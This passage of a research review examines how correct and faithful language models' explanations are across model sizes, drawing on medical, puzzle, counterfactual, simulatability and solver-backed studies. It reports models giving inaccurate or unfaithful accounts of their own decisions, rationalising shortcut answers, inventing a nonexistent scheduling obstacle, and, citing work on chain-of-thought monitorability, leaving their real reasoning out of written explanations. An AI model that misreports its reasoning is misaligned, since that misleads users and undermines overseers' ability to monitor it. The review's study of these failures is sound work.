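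The three models were Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion) and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to write a long reasoning trace. Each classified 80 patients under three prompts, which asked it to work through eight questions, four questions or none. Two reviewers then read the responses for three kinds of error:

- An explanation correctness error is a conclusion that conflicts with its premise, with known facts or with the rules in the prompt. "The patient was not intubated so the final classification is IMV Only" is one, because IMV, invasive mechanical ventilation, requires a tube.
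- A restoration error is a mistake that the model later corrects without acknowledging it.
- An unfaithful shortcut is an illogical justification that the model presents as if it were sound.

The reviewers looked for the last two only in responses with the right classification.

All three models made errors of every kind. Mistral had the fewest explanation correctness errors, while Phi-4 and DeepSeek had more, in similar numbers. DeepSeek had the most restoration errors. Mistral's lower count was partly because it gave only a classification when the prompt had no questions, with no reasoning to get wrong. But Mistral was also the easiest to mislead. Its accuracy changed the most when the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, or examples that all had the same answer.

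The models made errors more often for patients who had received several kinds of support in sequence. Longer records did not clearly lead to more errors, which suggests that the models had more difficulty combining findings than reading long records.

The models often mistook any mention of a ventilator or its settings for evidence of a tube in the windpipe. In one response, the model wrote that records of mechanical ventilation and airway pressure indicated an oral tube, but a ventilator can also deliver air through a mask. Pungitore and colleagues attribute the mistake to a gap in the models' knowledge, even though the prompt briefly defined each treatment.

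The two reviewers often disagreed about whether a response contained an error, although both had helped define the categories. The study is good evidence that such errors are common in models of this size, but its ranking of the models is much less certain.

### Logic puzzles that supply every fact

Logic puzzles are a cleaner test of inference because the question contains all the facts needed to answer it. In a typical puzzle, the model gets a few rules, such as "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book", and has to work out which book is on the far left.

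Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edited puzzles of this kind from three public datasets. They translated each puzzle into symbols, changed one logical element (such as "right of" to "left of") and used a solver to find edits that left the correct answer unchanged. A language model then translated the edited rule back into English. Human annotators accepted 89 of 90 sampled translations.

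For the puzzles that allowed the most edits, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the reasoning. Premise fidelity means that the reasoning uses only information given in the question. Inference validity means that each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. Adding up the results for the 47 original puzzles, before any edits, gives:

| Model | Premise fidelity | Inference validity | Correct answer |
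|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23 | 12 | 15 |
| Gemma3-12B | 33 | 14 | 24 |
| Gemma3-27B | 31 | 18 | 26 |
| Llama3-8B | 18 | 5 | 20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41 | 38 | 41 |

Every model had more trouble with inferences than with premises. The puzzles required no outside knowledge, so missing facts cannot explain either kind of error. In the premise errors, the models invented rules or distorted the ones they were given, for example by changing the condition in an "if … then" statement. A false premise in an explanation can therefore come from misreading a fact as well as from never having learned it.

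Llama3-8B gave 20 correct answers in 47 responses, but only five responses had valid reasoning throughout, so at least 15 of the correct answers came with an invalid step. On the hardest set, from the American law school admission test, it answered seven puzzles correctly, but none of its responses had fully valid reasoning.

Within the Gemma family, larger models generally reasoned better. But Qwen3-4B did far better than Gemma3-27B, which is nearly seven times its size, so parameter count is a poor guide to reasoning ability across developers. Developers can apparently train a small model to make sound inferences, at least in puzzles.

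Even Qwen3-4B became less reliable as the edits accumulated. On 24 law school puzzles, responses with valid inferences fell from 18 to 14 after three edits, responses whose reasoning supported the final answer fell from 21 to 15, and correct answers fell from 21 to 18. With so few puzzles, some of the decline could be chance.

On the larger sets, Thatikonda and colleagues found that overall accuracy barely changed even though many individual answers switched between right and wrong. After one edit to the law school puzzles, Gemma3-27B's accuracy went from 32.6% to 33.0%, but 21% of its answers switched, as did 18% of Qwen3-4B's. A model that had worked out an answer from the rules should have been able to do so again after the edit.

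Memorization may also help explain why models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. When the researchers edited one set of puzzles so that the correct answers changed, Llama3-8B still gave the old answer to 42% of them, compared with 16% for Qwen3-4B. But these puzzles have only three possible answers, so a wrong answer chosen at random would match the old one about half the time.

A single model graded the reasoning. Its grades correlate strongly (0.9) with whether the final answer was right, which Thatikonda and colleagues take as reassuring. The correlation could also mean that the grader marked reasoning down because the final answer was wrong.

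### Explanations that contradict their own verdict

Inference can also fail at the last step, between the explanation and the answer. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested models as judges of other models' output. A judge had to decide, for example, whether a response encouraged harm or agreed with a reference text, and explain its verdict. Most of the information it needed was in the text it was judging.

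In an audit of three models' explanations, up to 98% were of high quality for both GPT-4o and QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 80–86%, depending on the prompt. The few poor explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ came from reading the task differently from the human annotator. Qwen2.5-7B's poor explanations were often too general or did not match its own verdict.

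A missing medical fact or formula can't explain why a model argues for "harmful" and then gives a verdict of "not harmful". This is also one of the few failures a reviewer can catch without expertise. However, the audit covered only three models, and Biskupski and Kleber say further work needs more objective measures of quality.

They also had six models review their own first verdicts. Nearly all became slightly or clearly worse judges, and Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B declined the most. As with the medical formulas, reviewing its answer did little to help a model that lacked what it needed to recognize the mistake.

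### Correct steps followed by wrong answers

Experiments on training small models give reason to doubt that better reasoning steps produce better answers. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models on questions paired with reasoning traces. Every training example had the correct final answer, but the traces were verifiably correct in one version of the data and incorrect in another. They then checked each step of the traces that the trained models wrote for new questions.

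Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces did not necessarily lower accuracy. Taken literally, the 28% is a share of all the problems, so it does not measure how often models wrote a correct trace but a wrong answer. The result still fits what Puduppully and colleagues found in school mathematics, where models trained on mismatched solutions answered most problems correctly.

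A related paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), describes the kind of question involved. Each question is about what was true at the same time as something else, and comes with a passage that lists facts with dates. For example, the passage might list a footballer's clubs and home towns, and the question might be which club he played for while he lived in Madrid. A correct trace states how the two periods relate and then gives the matching fact.

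The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Three of them did best after training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The short, verifiably correct traces and the deliberately incorrect ones gave the worst results, although readers rated the correct traces the clearest of four kinds. The DeepSeek-R1 traces were longer, more varied and different in content, so correctness was not the only difference. Extra text before the answer may help a small model even when a reader cannot follow that text.

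These experiments mean that a grader who finds a false step next to a wrong answer can't assume that the step caused the answer. But they concern models that had just learned to imitate a particular kind of trace, and they don't show that steps never matter. In the medical calculations, putting the right formula into the prompt changed the final answers a great deal.

### How far knowledge and logic can be separated

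Labels alone cannot fully separate missing facts from faulty inferences, because an argument may have an unstated premise. "The patient is on a ventilator, so there is a tube in the windpipe" is an invalid inference. Adding the premise that every ventilator needs such a tube makes the argument valid, but the premise is false. One grader could reasonably record a faulty inference and another a missing fact. Pungitore and colleagues count such mistakes as reasoning errors and attribute them to a lack of knowledge.

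A more informative test is to give a model the missing fact and see which errors go away. Supplying the formula removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's formula errors but left most of its arithmetic errors, so missing knowledge is a separate cause of errors. Faulty inference is also a cause, because it is common in puzzles that require no outside knowledge.

A model can also be much weaker at recalling facts than at making inferences. Qwen3-4B made valid inferences in 38 of the 47 puzzles, but without help it completed only 26% of the medical equations correctly. With the formula and a program for the arithmetic, it completed 69% correctly. A good reference library may help such a model more than extra parameters would. Llama3-8B and the smallest Gemma models would need help with the reasoning as well.

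There is probably no general ratio of missing facts to faulty inferences, because tasks that ask for obscure facts will produce more missing facts and tasks with many steps will produce more faulty inferences. None of the studies here gives such a ratio, and the comparison of larger and smaller medical models can't provide one because its models differed in both knowledge and reasoning.

Errors about the individual patient are the hardest to remove. With both aids, Llama-3.1-8B still took a wrong value from the notes 237 times and misread the notes' clinical meaning 223 times, about a quarter fewer than without the aids. The correct values are in the patient's notes, not in any reference library, so a reviewer has to compare the explanation with the notes to find these errors.

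## Whether larger models explain their own decisions more faithfully

More knowledge and better inference make a model's explanations more correct, but a correct explanation can still be unfaithful, as in the amoxicillin example. Researchers therefore can't tell whether larger models are also more faithful just by reading their explanations. Instead, they change the question given to the model and check whether it behaves as its explanation would suggest.

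### Asking a model to change its own answer

One test has the model edit a text so that its own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran it in three stages:

1. The model classifies a text. Given a film review that reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", it answers "negative".
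2. The researchers ask the model to change as little as possible so that the answer would be "positive". The model might write that the movie was engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising.
3. The model classifies the edited review. If it now answers "positive", the edit has worked.

The flip rate is the number of edits that change the model's answer divided by the number of texts. An edit counts as an explanation because it implies that the answer depended on the words the model replaced. If the answer stays the same, that explanation was wrong.

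Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and on a second task, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Averaging their results over three versions of the prompt gives these flip rates:

| Model | Film reviews | Statements and passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 89% | 88% |
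| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 87% | 94% |

Across all the settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of size. This average combines a steep rise among smaller models with a plateau among larger ones. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose 86 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters but did not rise further between 8 and 70 billion. On the second task it was still improving at 70 billion, so the size at which the gains level off depends on the task.

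The smallest models may score badly for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. A model that labels almost every review "negative" will rarely flip its answer, however it rewrites the review. A high flip rate doesn't require much self-knowledge either. Anyone who knows English can make a negative review positive by replacing the critical words, and a competent classifier will then change its label.

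Finding the smallest change that would flip the answer is harder. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model rates at high risk of heart disease. Suppose the model would switch to low risk at 110. An explanation that a pressure of 80 would have changed the answer is true, but it gives a clinician little information about the model's threshold.

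Mayne's team first recorded how seven models answered every possible case in three simple datasets. When asked for a change to a case that would flip their answer, the models nearly always found one, but it was often much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually changed too little and the answer stayed the same. The strongest models did only slightly better than the weaker ones.

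Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits, and the edited texts stayed fairly close to the originals at most model sizes. But they don't claim that a smaller edit would have failed to flip the model's decision. Their flip rates are good evidence that larger models can identify which words matter for a task, but weaker evidence that they can identify how they make their own decisions.

One version of the prompt, which told the model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those, made the explanations more plausible but often less faithful. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits in passages that human annotators had marked as relevant rose from 43% to 60%, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. A reader comparing the two sets of edits by eye would probably have preferred the less faithful set.

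### Predicting a model's answer to a similar case

Another test measures simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer a similar case. Suppose a model answers that a 45-year-old man does not have heart disease and explains that he is fairly young. A second model, the predictor, must guess how the first will answer for a 62-year-old man with an otherwise identical record. It guesses once after seeing only the answer about the younger man, and again after also reading the explanation. The researchers then give the first model the older man's case and check both guesses against its answer.

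Mayne is also the lead author of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which applied this test to 18 models. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy, the paper's measure is:

gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

The denominator is the predictor's error rate without the explanation. The gain is the share of those errors that the explanation removes, less any new errors it causes. Explanations from the largest Qwen 3 model raised the predictor's accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of about 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, or 36%.

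The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and the moral dilemmas of driverless cars. Most of the pairs differed in only one or two features. Averaged over five predictors, the gains were:

| Family | Gain, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0% (0.6B), 15.8% (1.7B), 24.2% (4B), 29.2% (8B), 33.9% (14B), 35.6% (32B) |
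| Gemma 3 | 17.5% (1B), 36.5% (4B), 33.7% (12B), 34.9% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 32.8% (nano), 34.3% (mini), 34.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8% (Haiku), 33.8% (Sonnet), 28.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8% (Flash), 28.4% (Pro) |

Every model's explanations helped. The Qwen 3 models improved with each increase in size, but the three proprietary families showed no clear trend. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so the size order within each family is a guess based on how the companies market the models.

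Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering past a modest level of capability. The table supports this, since all the proprietary models, and all the open-weight ones with at least eight billion parameters, have gains between 27% and 36%.

The threshold can't be a particular number of parameters, because Gemma 3 reached its plateau by four billion, when Qwen 3 was still 12 points behind and had nearly half of its improvement to come. Capability here doesn't mean accuracy on the task either. On the six datasets with known outcomes, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 55% of the time and the 8-billion one 62%, yet the larger model's explanations were better guides to its behaviour. Until someone measures the relevant capability separately, the threshold mainly describes the plateau.

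Training may matter as much as size. In Olmo 3, a model family with published intermediate versions, the gain rose during the later stages of training while the number of parameters stayed the same. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer before answering raised its gain only slightly, and doing the same with GPT-5.2 had no clear benefit.

The plateau might also occur because the predictors cannot distinguish a good explanation from a better one. Random variation in the models' answers is not the main limit on the gain. The researchers estimate that a perfect predictor would reach a gain of 78% for the largest Qwen model and 91% for the largest Gemma, far above the observed 35%.

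The size of the gain depends on the predictor. The study's three weaker predictors made about a third fewer errors with explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash made just under a quarter fewer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. They also helped human participants predict GPT-4's answers. The gains for the predictor models depended heavily on how Hong and Roth had altered the questions, so the 11–36.5% range shouldn't be applied to other settings.

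### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation can help a predictor without containing information available only to the model that wrote it. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The predictor's gain fell in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the three largest Qwen models, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%.

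The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically clear, but another model's explanation still provides about nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations' shared content can be faithful, because if two models both give age a lot of weight, either one's explanation fits both. But a model can also score well by describing how models generally treat such cases.

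Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar in reading comprehension. A reasoning trace from Llama-3-8B raised the predictor's accuracy by 24 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by 18 for other models' answers. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, the Qwen models' explanations were more useful than their traces, which were five times as long. The results may differ because Hong and Roth asked a follow-up question about the same passage, so a trace that went through the passage in detail could help the predictor find the answer.

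A model whose explanations are good on average can still give badly misleading ones. In one dilemma, a driverless car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

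Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in roughly 6–9% for the larger and proprietary models they list. Explanations helped least on the dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. All four Gemma models' explanations made predictions on the dilemmas worse, so passing the supposed threshold did not make explanations reliable on every subject.

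### Why earlier studies found different trends

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites earlier studies that found positive, mixed and negative effects of model size on faithfulness. The studies probably disagree largely because they tested different things.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) report the positive result in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. It first judged that there wasn't enough information to tell. When they described the building as "greyish", the model switched to "outdoors" with 94% probability, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

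An older score for this test is how often explanations mention the words that changed an answer, so a model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also used measures of whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger models did better on every measure.

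Those models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, which includes the sizes where the two 2026 studies found the steepest improvement. A study of only larger models would probably find a weaker trend. Matton and colleagues (2025) got the negative result by changing whole concepts rather than inserting single words. They also found models less faithful on ethical issues, so the mix of questions may also affect the result.

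Other researchers have tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes beforehand. Siegel and colleagues call this causal faithfulness and distinguish it from whether an explanation accurately describes the decision. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or corrupted reasoning traces and found that larger models' answers often depended on them less, as Xin (2026) recounts in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* Bentham and colleagues (2024) replied that this measure of dependence closely tracked accuracy, and that small models' bias toward certain answer options distorted it.

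Xin found the opposite trend on a task where models need to write out the steps. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to say where they end up after a series of swaps, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, it must have depended on the written steps. This happened in 16–18% of runs for the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B and in 97–100% for the versions of Qwen3-14B.

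A model that can't keep track of the boxes can't carry the planted error forward either, which would lower the small models' scores. But when Xin counted only problems the model had solved correctly before the edit, Qwen3-0.6B's rate was still only about 40%.

The two trends are compatible. On an easy question, a large model may be able to answer correctly without a trace, so corrupting the trace changes little. But on the box problems with four or more swaps, even the best models did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing the steps. They relied on the written steps even when these contained a planted error, which they rarely corrected.

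### A clinical measure on which correct answers score lower

If larger models tend to be both more accurate and more faithful, one might expect correct answers to come with more faithful explanations. Bolla and colleagues found the reverse. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and asked each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Their score is:

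faithfulness = listed concepts whose removal changes the answer / all listed concepts

One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed five concepts. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60.

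Scores averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Correct answers scored lower for all six models, though the difference for one could easily be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them in plausible clinical language.

A low score may come from an unfaithful explanation, but it can also occur when an answer has more support than it needs. For example, if a patient has two findings that are each enough for the diagnosis, the model may use both and list both. Removing either one doesn't change the answer, so a perfectly faithful explanation scores zero. Exam questions can cause the same problem because they often contain several clues to the right answer.

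Wrong answers have the opposite problem, because an unsure model may change its answer after any edit, or with no edit at all. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs on the same unedited question will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With a 95% to 5% split, they will disagree 9.5% of the time. Unless the removal test suppressed it, this variation could produce much of the gap between correct and incorrect answers even if no explanation were faithful.

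The study's other results fit this account. Scores were lower when a model answered a question more consistently (a rank correlation of −0.466) and higher when the question was harder (0.408). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model may answer consistently because it relies on a stable shortcut, but it may equally do so because it has plenty of evidence.

In the newborn example, two of the three removals that changed the answer were of DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. These are the model's own conclusions, not findings in the case, so it is unclear what there was to remove.

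Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept from the text may leave the model's stored knowledge of it intact, and that their score measures how sensitive the answer is to the removal rather than what happens inside the model. To separate shortcuts from strong evidence, one could remove all the listed concepts together and compare the effect with that of removing details the model did not list. Repeating the unedited question would show how often the answer changes by itself.

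### Reasoning that strong models do not write down

Strong models can increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training. A strong model may therefore write a correct and orderly explanation that leaves out the reasoning behind its answer or describes different reasoning.

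On Xin's box problems, the larger model was also better at answering without written steps. When the problem had only two swaps, the standard version of Qwen3-0.6B gave the right arrangement 9% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 58% of the time. A reviewer can still check whether a strong model's explanation supports its answer, but the easier the problem is for the model, the less reason there is to assume that the answer came from the written steps.

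## Small models that write up the conclusions of a detector or solver

A developer who does not trust a small model's reasoning can have another program reach the conclusion and use the model only to explain it. This also makes it easier to check whether the explanation is faithful, because a conventional program can list the measurements or rules behind its conclusion, and a reviewer can compare the explanation with that list.

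### Sensor alarms in plain language

A sensor in a plant can give an unexpected reading because the process has changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the control room. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) used statistical detectors to choose between these causes, or to return "undetermined", and local models to explain the choice to the operator. The 260 test incidents came from a simulation of tank levels and vessel temperatures, so the true causes were known. The detectors got 234 incidents right (90%).

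Each model received the detectors' verdict, the evidence for it and a list of follow-up checks. It had to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. A program then applied six rules:

1. The reply is a single JSON object with a cause, an explanation and a next check.
2. The cause is the one the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation also occurs in the facts, allowing for rounding.
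4. The next check is one of the two permitted for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, according to a list of phrases.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

Under the third rule, a number *x* with *d* decimals passes if the facts contain some number *a* with |*x* − *a*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. If the facts contain 4.23, for example, 4.2 passes because it is off by 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, but 4.3 fails. When a reply broke any rule, or the model failed to respond, the operator saw a fixed template instead.

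Four models, one of them run in two software frameworks, wrote 1,300 explanations, of which 1,296 passed. The other four explanations lacked a closing brace. The prompt included the rules, so the pass rate mostly measures how well the models follow instructions.

Klymenko rated 50 explanations that the rules had accepted and judged 46 of them faithful to the verdict and its evidence. All four failures came from Qwen2.5-7B. Three described growing noise in the signal as a bias, which is a constant offset, and the fourth described a sudden step as "bias or drift". Each correctly identified the broad cause as a failing instrument but gave the wrong mechanism, which none of the rules check.

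Two more explanations said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, which was actually the time between the first alarm and the verdict. They passed because the number appears in the facts. Klymenko noted these two without counting them as unfaithful, and did the same with eight others: seven named one kind of data corruption when the evidence allowed three, and one called an undetermined case a sensor issue. A stricter rater could have counted all ten as unfaithful, leaving 36 faithful explanations instead of 46. Klymenko was the only rater and had also built the system.

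The smallest model, Llama 3.2, had no failures, but eight of its ten rated explanations only restated the definition of the cause. One explanation was "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process". Such a sentence can't misstate the evidence because it doesn't mention any, and the operator learns nothing beyond the verdict.

Klymenko also asked the models to find the cause themselves, once from the detectors' evidence without the verdict and once from the raw readings:

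| Model | Explanations that quote a measurement | Median time | Rated faithful | Own verdict correct, from evidence | Own verdict correct, from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14% | 0.23 s | 10 of 10 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 0.47 s | 16 of 20 | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 0.61 s | 10 of 10 | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% | 14.7 s | 10 of 10 | 52% | 41% |

The models' differences in ability show mainly in how much of the evidence they use. The sample is too small to rank them on faithfulness, because a model with no failures in ten could still have a true failure rate above 25%.

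All four models were far worse than the detectors at identifying the cause of an incident. Given only the readings, Llama 3.2 blamed the instrument in 258 of the 260 incidents and Qwen2.5-7B in 259. The instrument was at fault in 100, so always blaming it would also score 38%. Mistral answered "undetermined" 190 times. The models did better when given the detectors' evidence, but they recognised only 20 to 57 of the 100 cases of data corruption, while the detectors caught all 100.

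These models could therefore write acceptable explanations for verdicts they would often have got wrong themselves. Explanations written this way depend much less on the model's reasoning, but their correctness depends on the detectors. In the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, every accepted explanation gave the wrong cause, as the second rule requires. An operator would have read a fluent explanation that cited genuine measurements but reached a false conclusion.

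Having Qwen2.5-7B double-check the detectors would not have helped, because they were about as likely to be wrong when it disagreed with them as when it agreed. The detectors were wrong in nine of the 98 incidents where the model's own verdict differed from theirs (9%) and in 17 of the 162 where it matched (10%).

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model could narrow the gap. Real plants also have maintenance logs and neighbouring sensors, which might help a model more than they help the detectors.

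### Why a course cannot move to another semester

A constraint solver is a program that searches for a solution satisfying a set of rules. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, used one to plan a bachelor's degree in information technology around the job a student wants. The student can then ask why a course isn't in a particular semester, and the system answers in four steps:

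1. It adds the student's wish to the rules and has the solver look for a plan that is at least as good as the recommended one.
2. If there is no such plan, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting rules. Dropping any one rule from a minimal set would end the conflict within it.
3. The system turns each rule into a sentence with a template and links the rules that bear on the same decisions. This is the graph of reasons.
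4. GPT-4o turns the graph into prose.

In the paper's example, the degree has six semesters, alternating between autumn and spring and starting in autumn. The recommended plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. The course is a prerequisite for both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, which run only in spring. A student needs one of those two before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, they couldn't take either of the spring courses until semester 6, which would leave no semester for Operating Systems Programming. GPT-4o, working from the graph, correctly explained that semester 4 would be too late.

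Without the graph, the model answered a similar question with a false explanation. Asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, it wrote that putting it there "would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects". But the student could take Programming Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5. The question implied that there was an obstacle, and the model made one up. With the solver, the system finds no conflict and tells the student that the alternative plan is equally good. The true and false explanations sound much alike, and a student could tell them apart only by working through the timetable.

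The solver does not prevent wording errors. Lera-Leri and colleagues consider the semester 4 explanation free of mistakes, but it says that both middle courses "need to be completed before" Operating Systems Programming. The rule requires only one of them, and the recommended plan omits Object Oriented Programming.

The set of rules in the example is also not quite minimal, because it includes the rule that Operating Systems Programming runs only in autumn, which the argument above didn't need. That rule still matters to a student who wants to remove the obstacle. If the university began to offer Programming Techniques in autumn, the student could take it in semester 5, but Operating Systems Programming would then fall in semester 6, in spring, when it doesn't run. Even a minimal set describes only one conflict, and there may be others.

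The paper's main experiment tests a narrower point than the semester 3 example suggests. GPT-4o received the solver's reasons either as a graph or as a plain list, for 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about project schedules. For degree plans, it mentioned 84% of the reasons with the graph and 64% with the list. For project schedules, it mentioned 85% with the graph and 69% with the list. With fewer than five reasons, the list worked as well as the graph. These percentages count any mention of a reason, so the rule that the model misstated gets full credit.

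No one has measured how often GPT-4o invents obstacles when it works without the solver. The degree-plan explanations are meant for undergraduates, but by a standard readability formula they require about 21 years of education. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to test the system with students.

### Explanations as steps that a program can carry out

When no detector or solver exists for a task, a program may still be able to check the model's reasoning. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had models write explanations as steps to carry out, without intermediate results or the answer. An executor that never saw the question then followed the steps, using GPT-4o-mini to interpret them and calculators and rule-based tools to carry them out. If the executor reached the right answer, the steps contained a complete solution.

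About 98% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers on school mathematics passed this test, averaged over four ways of prompting it. Only 39% passed on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Yang takes this as a sign that the stated reasoning rarely contains what produced the answer. However, a sound step such as "look up where the director was born" also fails if the executor has no source to consult.

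Differences on the same questions are more informative. On a set of logic and general reasoning tasks, GPT-4o-mini had nearly equal accuracy with two prompts, 71.5% and 70%. When the prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, 96% of the correct answers survived, compared with 46% when the model had to write a plan first.

A model's ability affected its accuracy more than it affected the share of its correct answers that survived. Seven models scored between 48% and 98.5% on competition mathematics, but at least 90% of each model's correct answers survived. Weaker models mostly differed in having fewer correct answers to explain, though there were exceptions. On the reasoning tasks, 82% of GPT-4.1-nano's correct answers survived, compared with all of Qwen3.5-35B's.

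An explanation can pass the test with a wrong step, because the program compares only the final answer. The solution that added the number of manatees instead of salivary glands would pass, since both numbers were 21. The test also needs an answer key. Without one, a program can check only whether the steps lead to the model's own answer, and the sodium correction with the wrong formula would pass, because 127 + 0.016 × 527 is easy to execute. An explanation that passes may also be unfaithful, since the model may have reached the answer another way.

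### Whether a fixed format weakens reasoning

Systems like these require output in a fixed form, which may itself make a model reason worse, as may have happened on the Spanish residency exam. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76% in free text to 49% when it had to fill in given JSON fields. Llama-3-8B's fell from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%. Software could not read about 23% of Llama's JSON answers and 60% of Haiku's, so broken formatting may explain much of their loss. GPT-3.5's answers were almost always readable.

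One cause was that, on a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without reasoning first. On classification tasks, a fixed format sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at choosing among 49 diagnoses, perhaps because the format ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

In 2024, the company dottxt objected that the comparison was unfair (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, *Constrained Decoding*, 2026). Since then, researchers have tried to separate two possible causes, the request for a format in the prompt and the use of software to enforce it by blocking every token that would break the format.

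In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute the lower scores of models writing in a set format to the request for that format. Six open-weight models scored an average of 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so broken formatting can't explain the loss. The request alone didn't lower scores for three of the four proprietary models.

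Nguyen and colleagues agree, and offer a proof that enforcement is harmless under certain conditions. At each step *t* of writing the correct answer, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling divides the probability of the next correct token by *Z*ₜ, which is at most 1. Over the whole answer:

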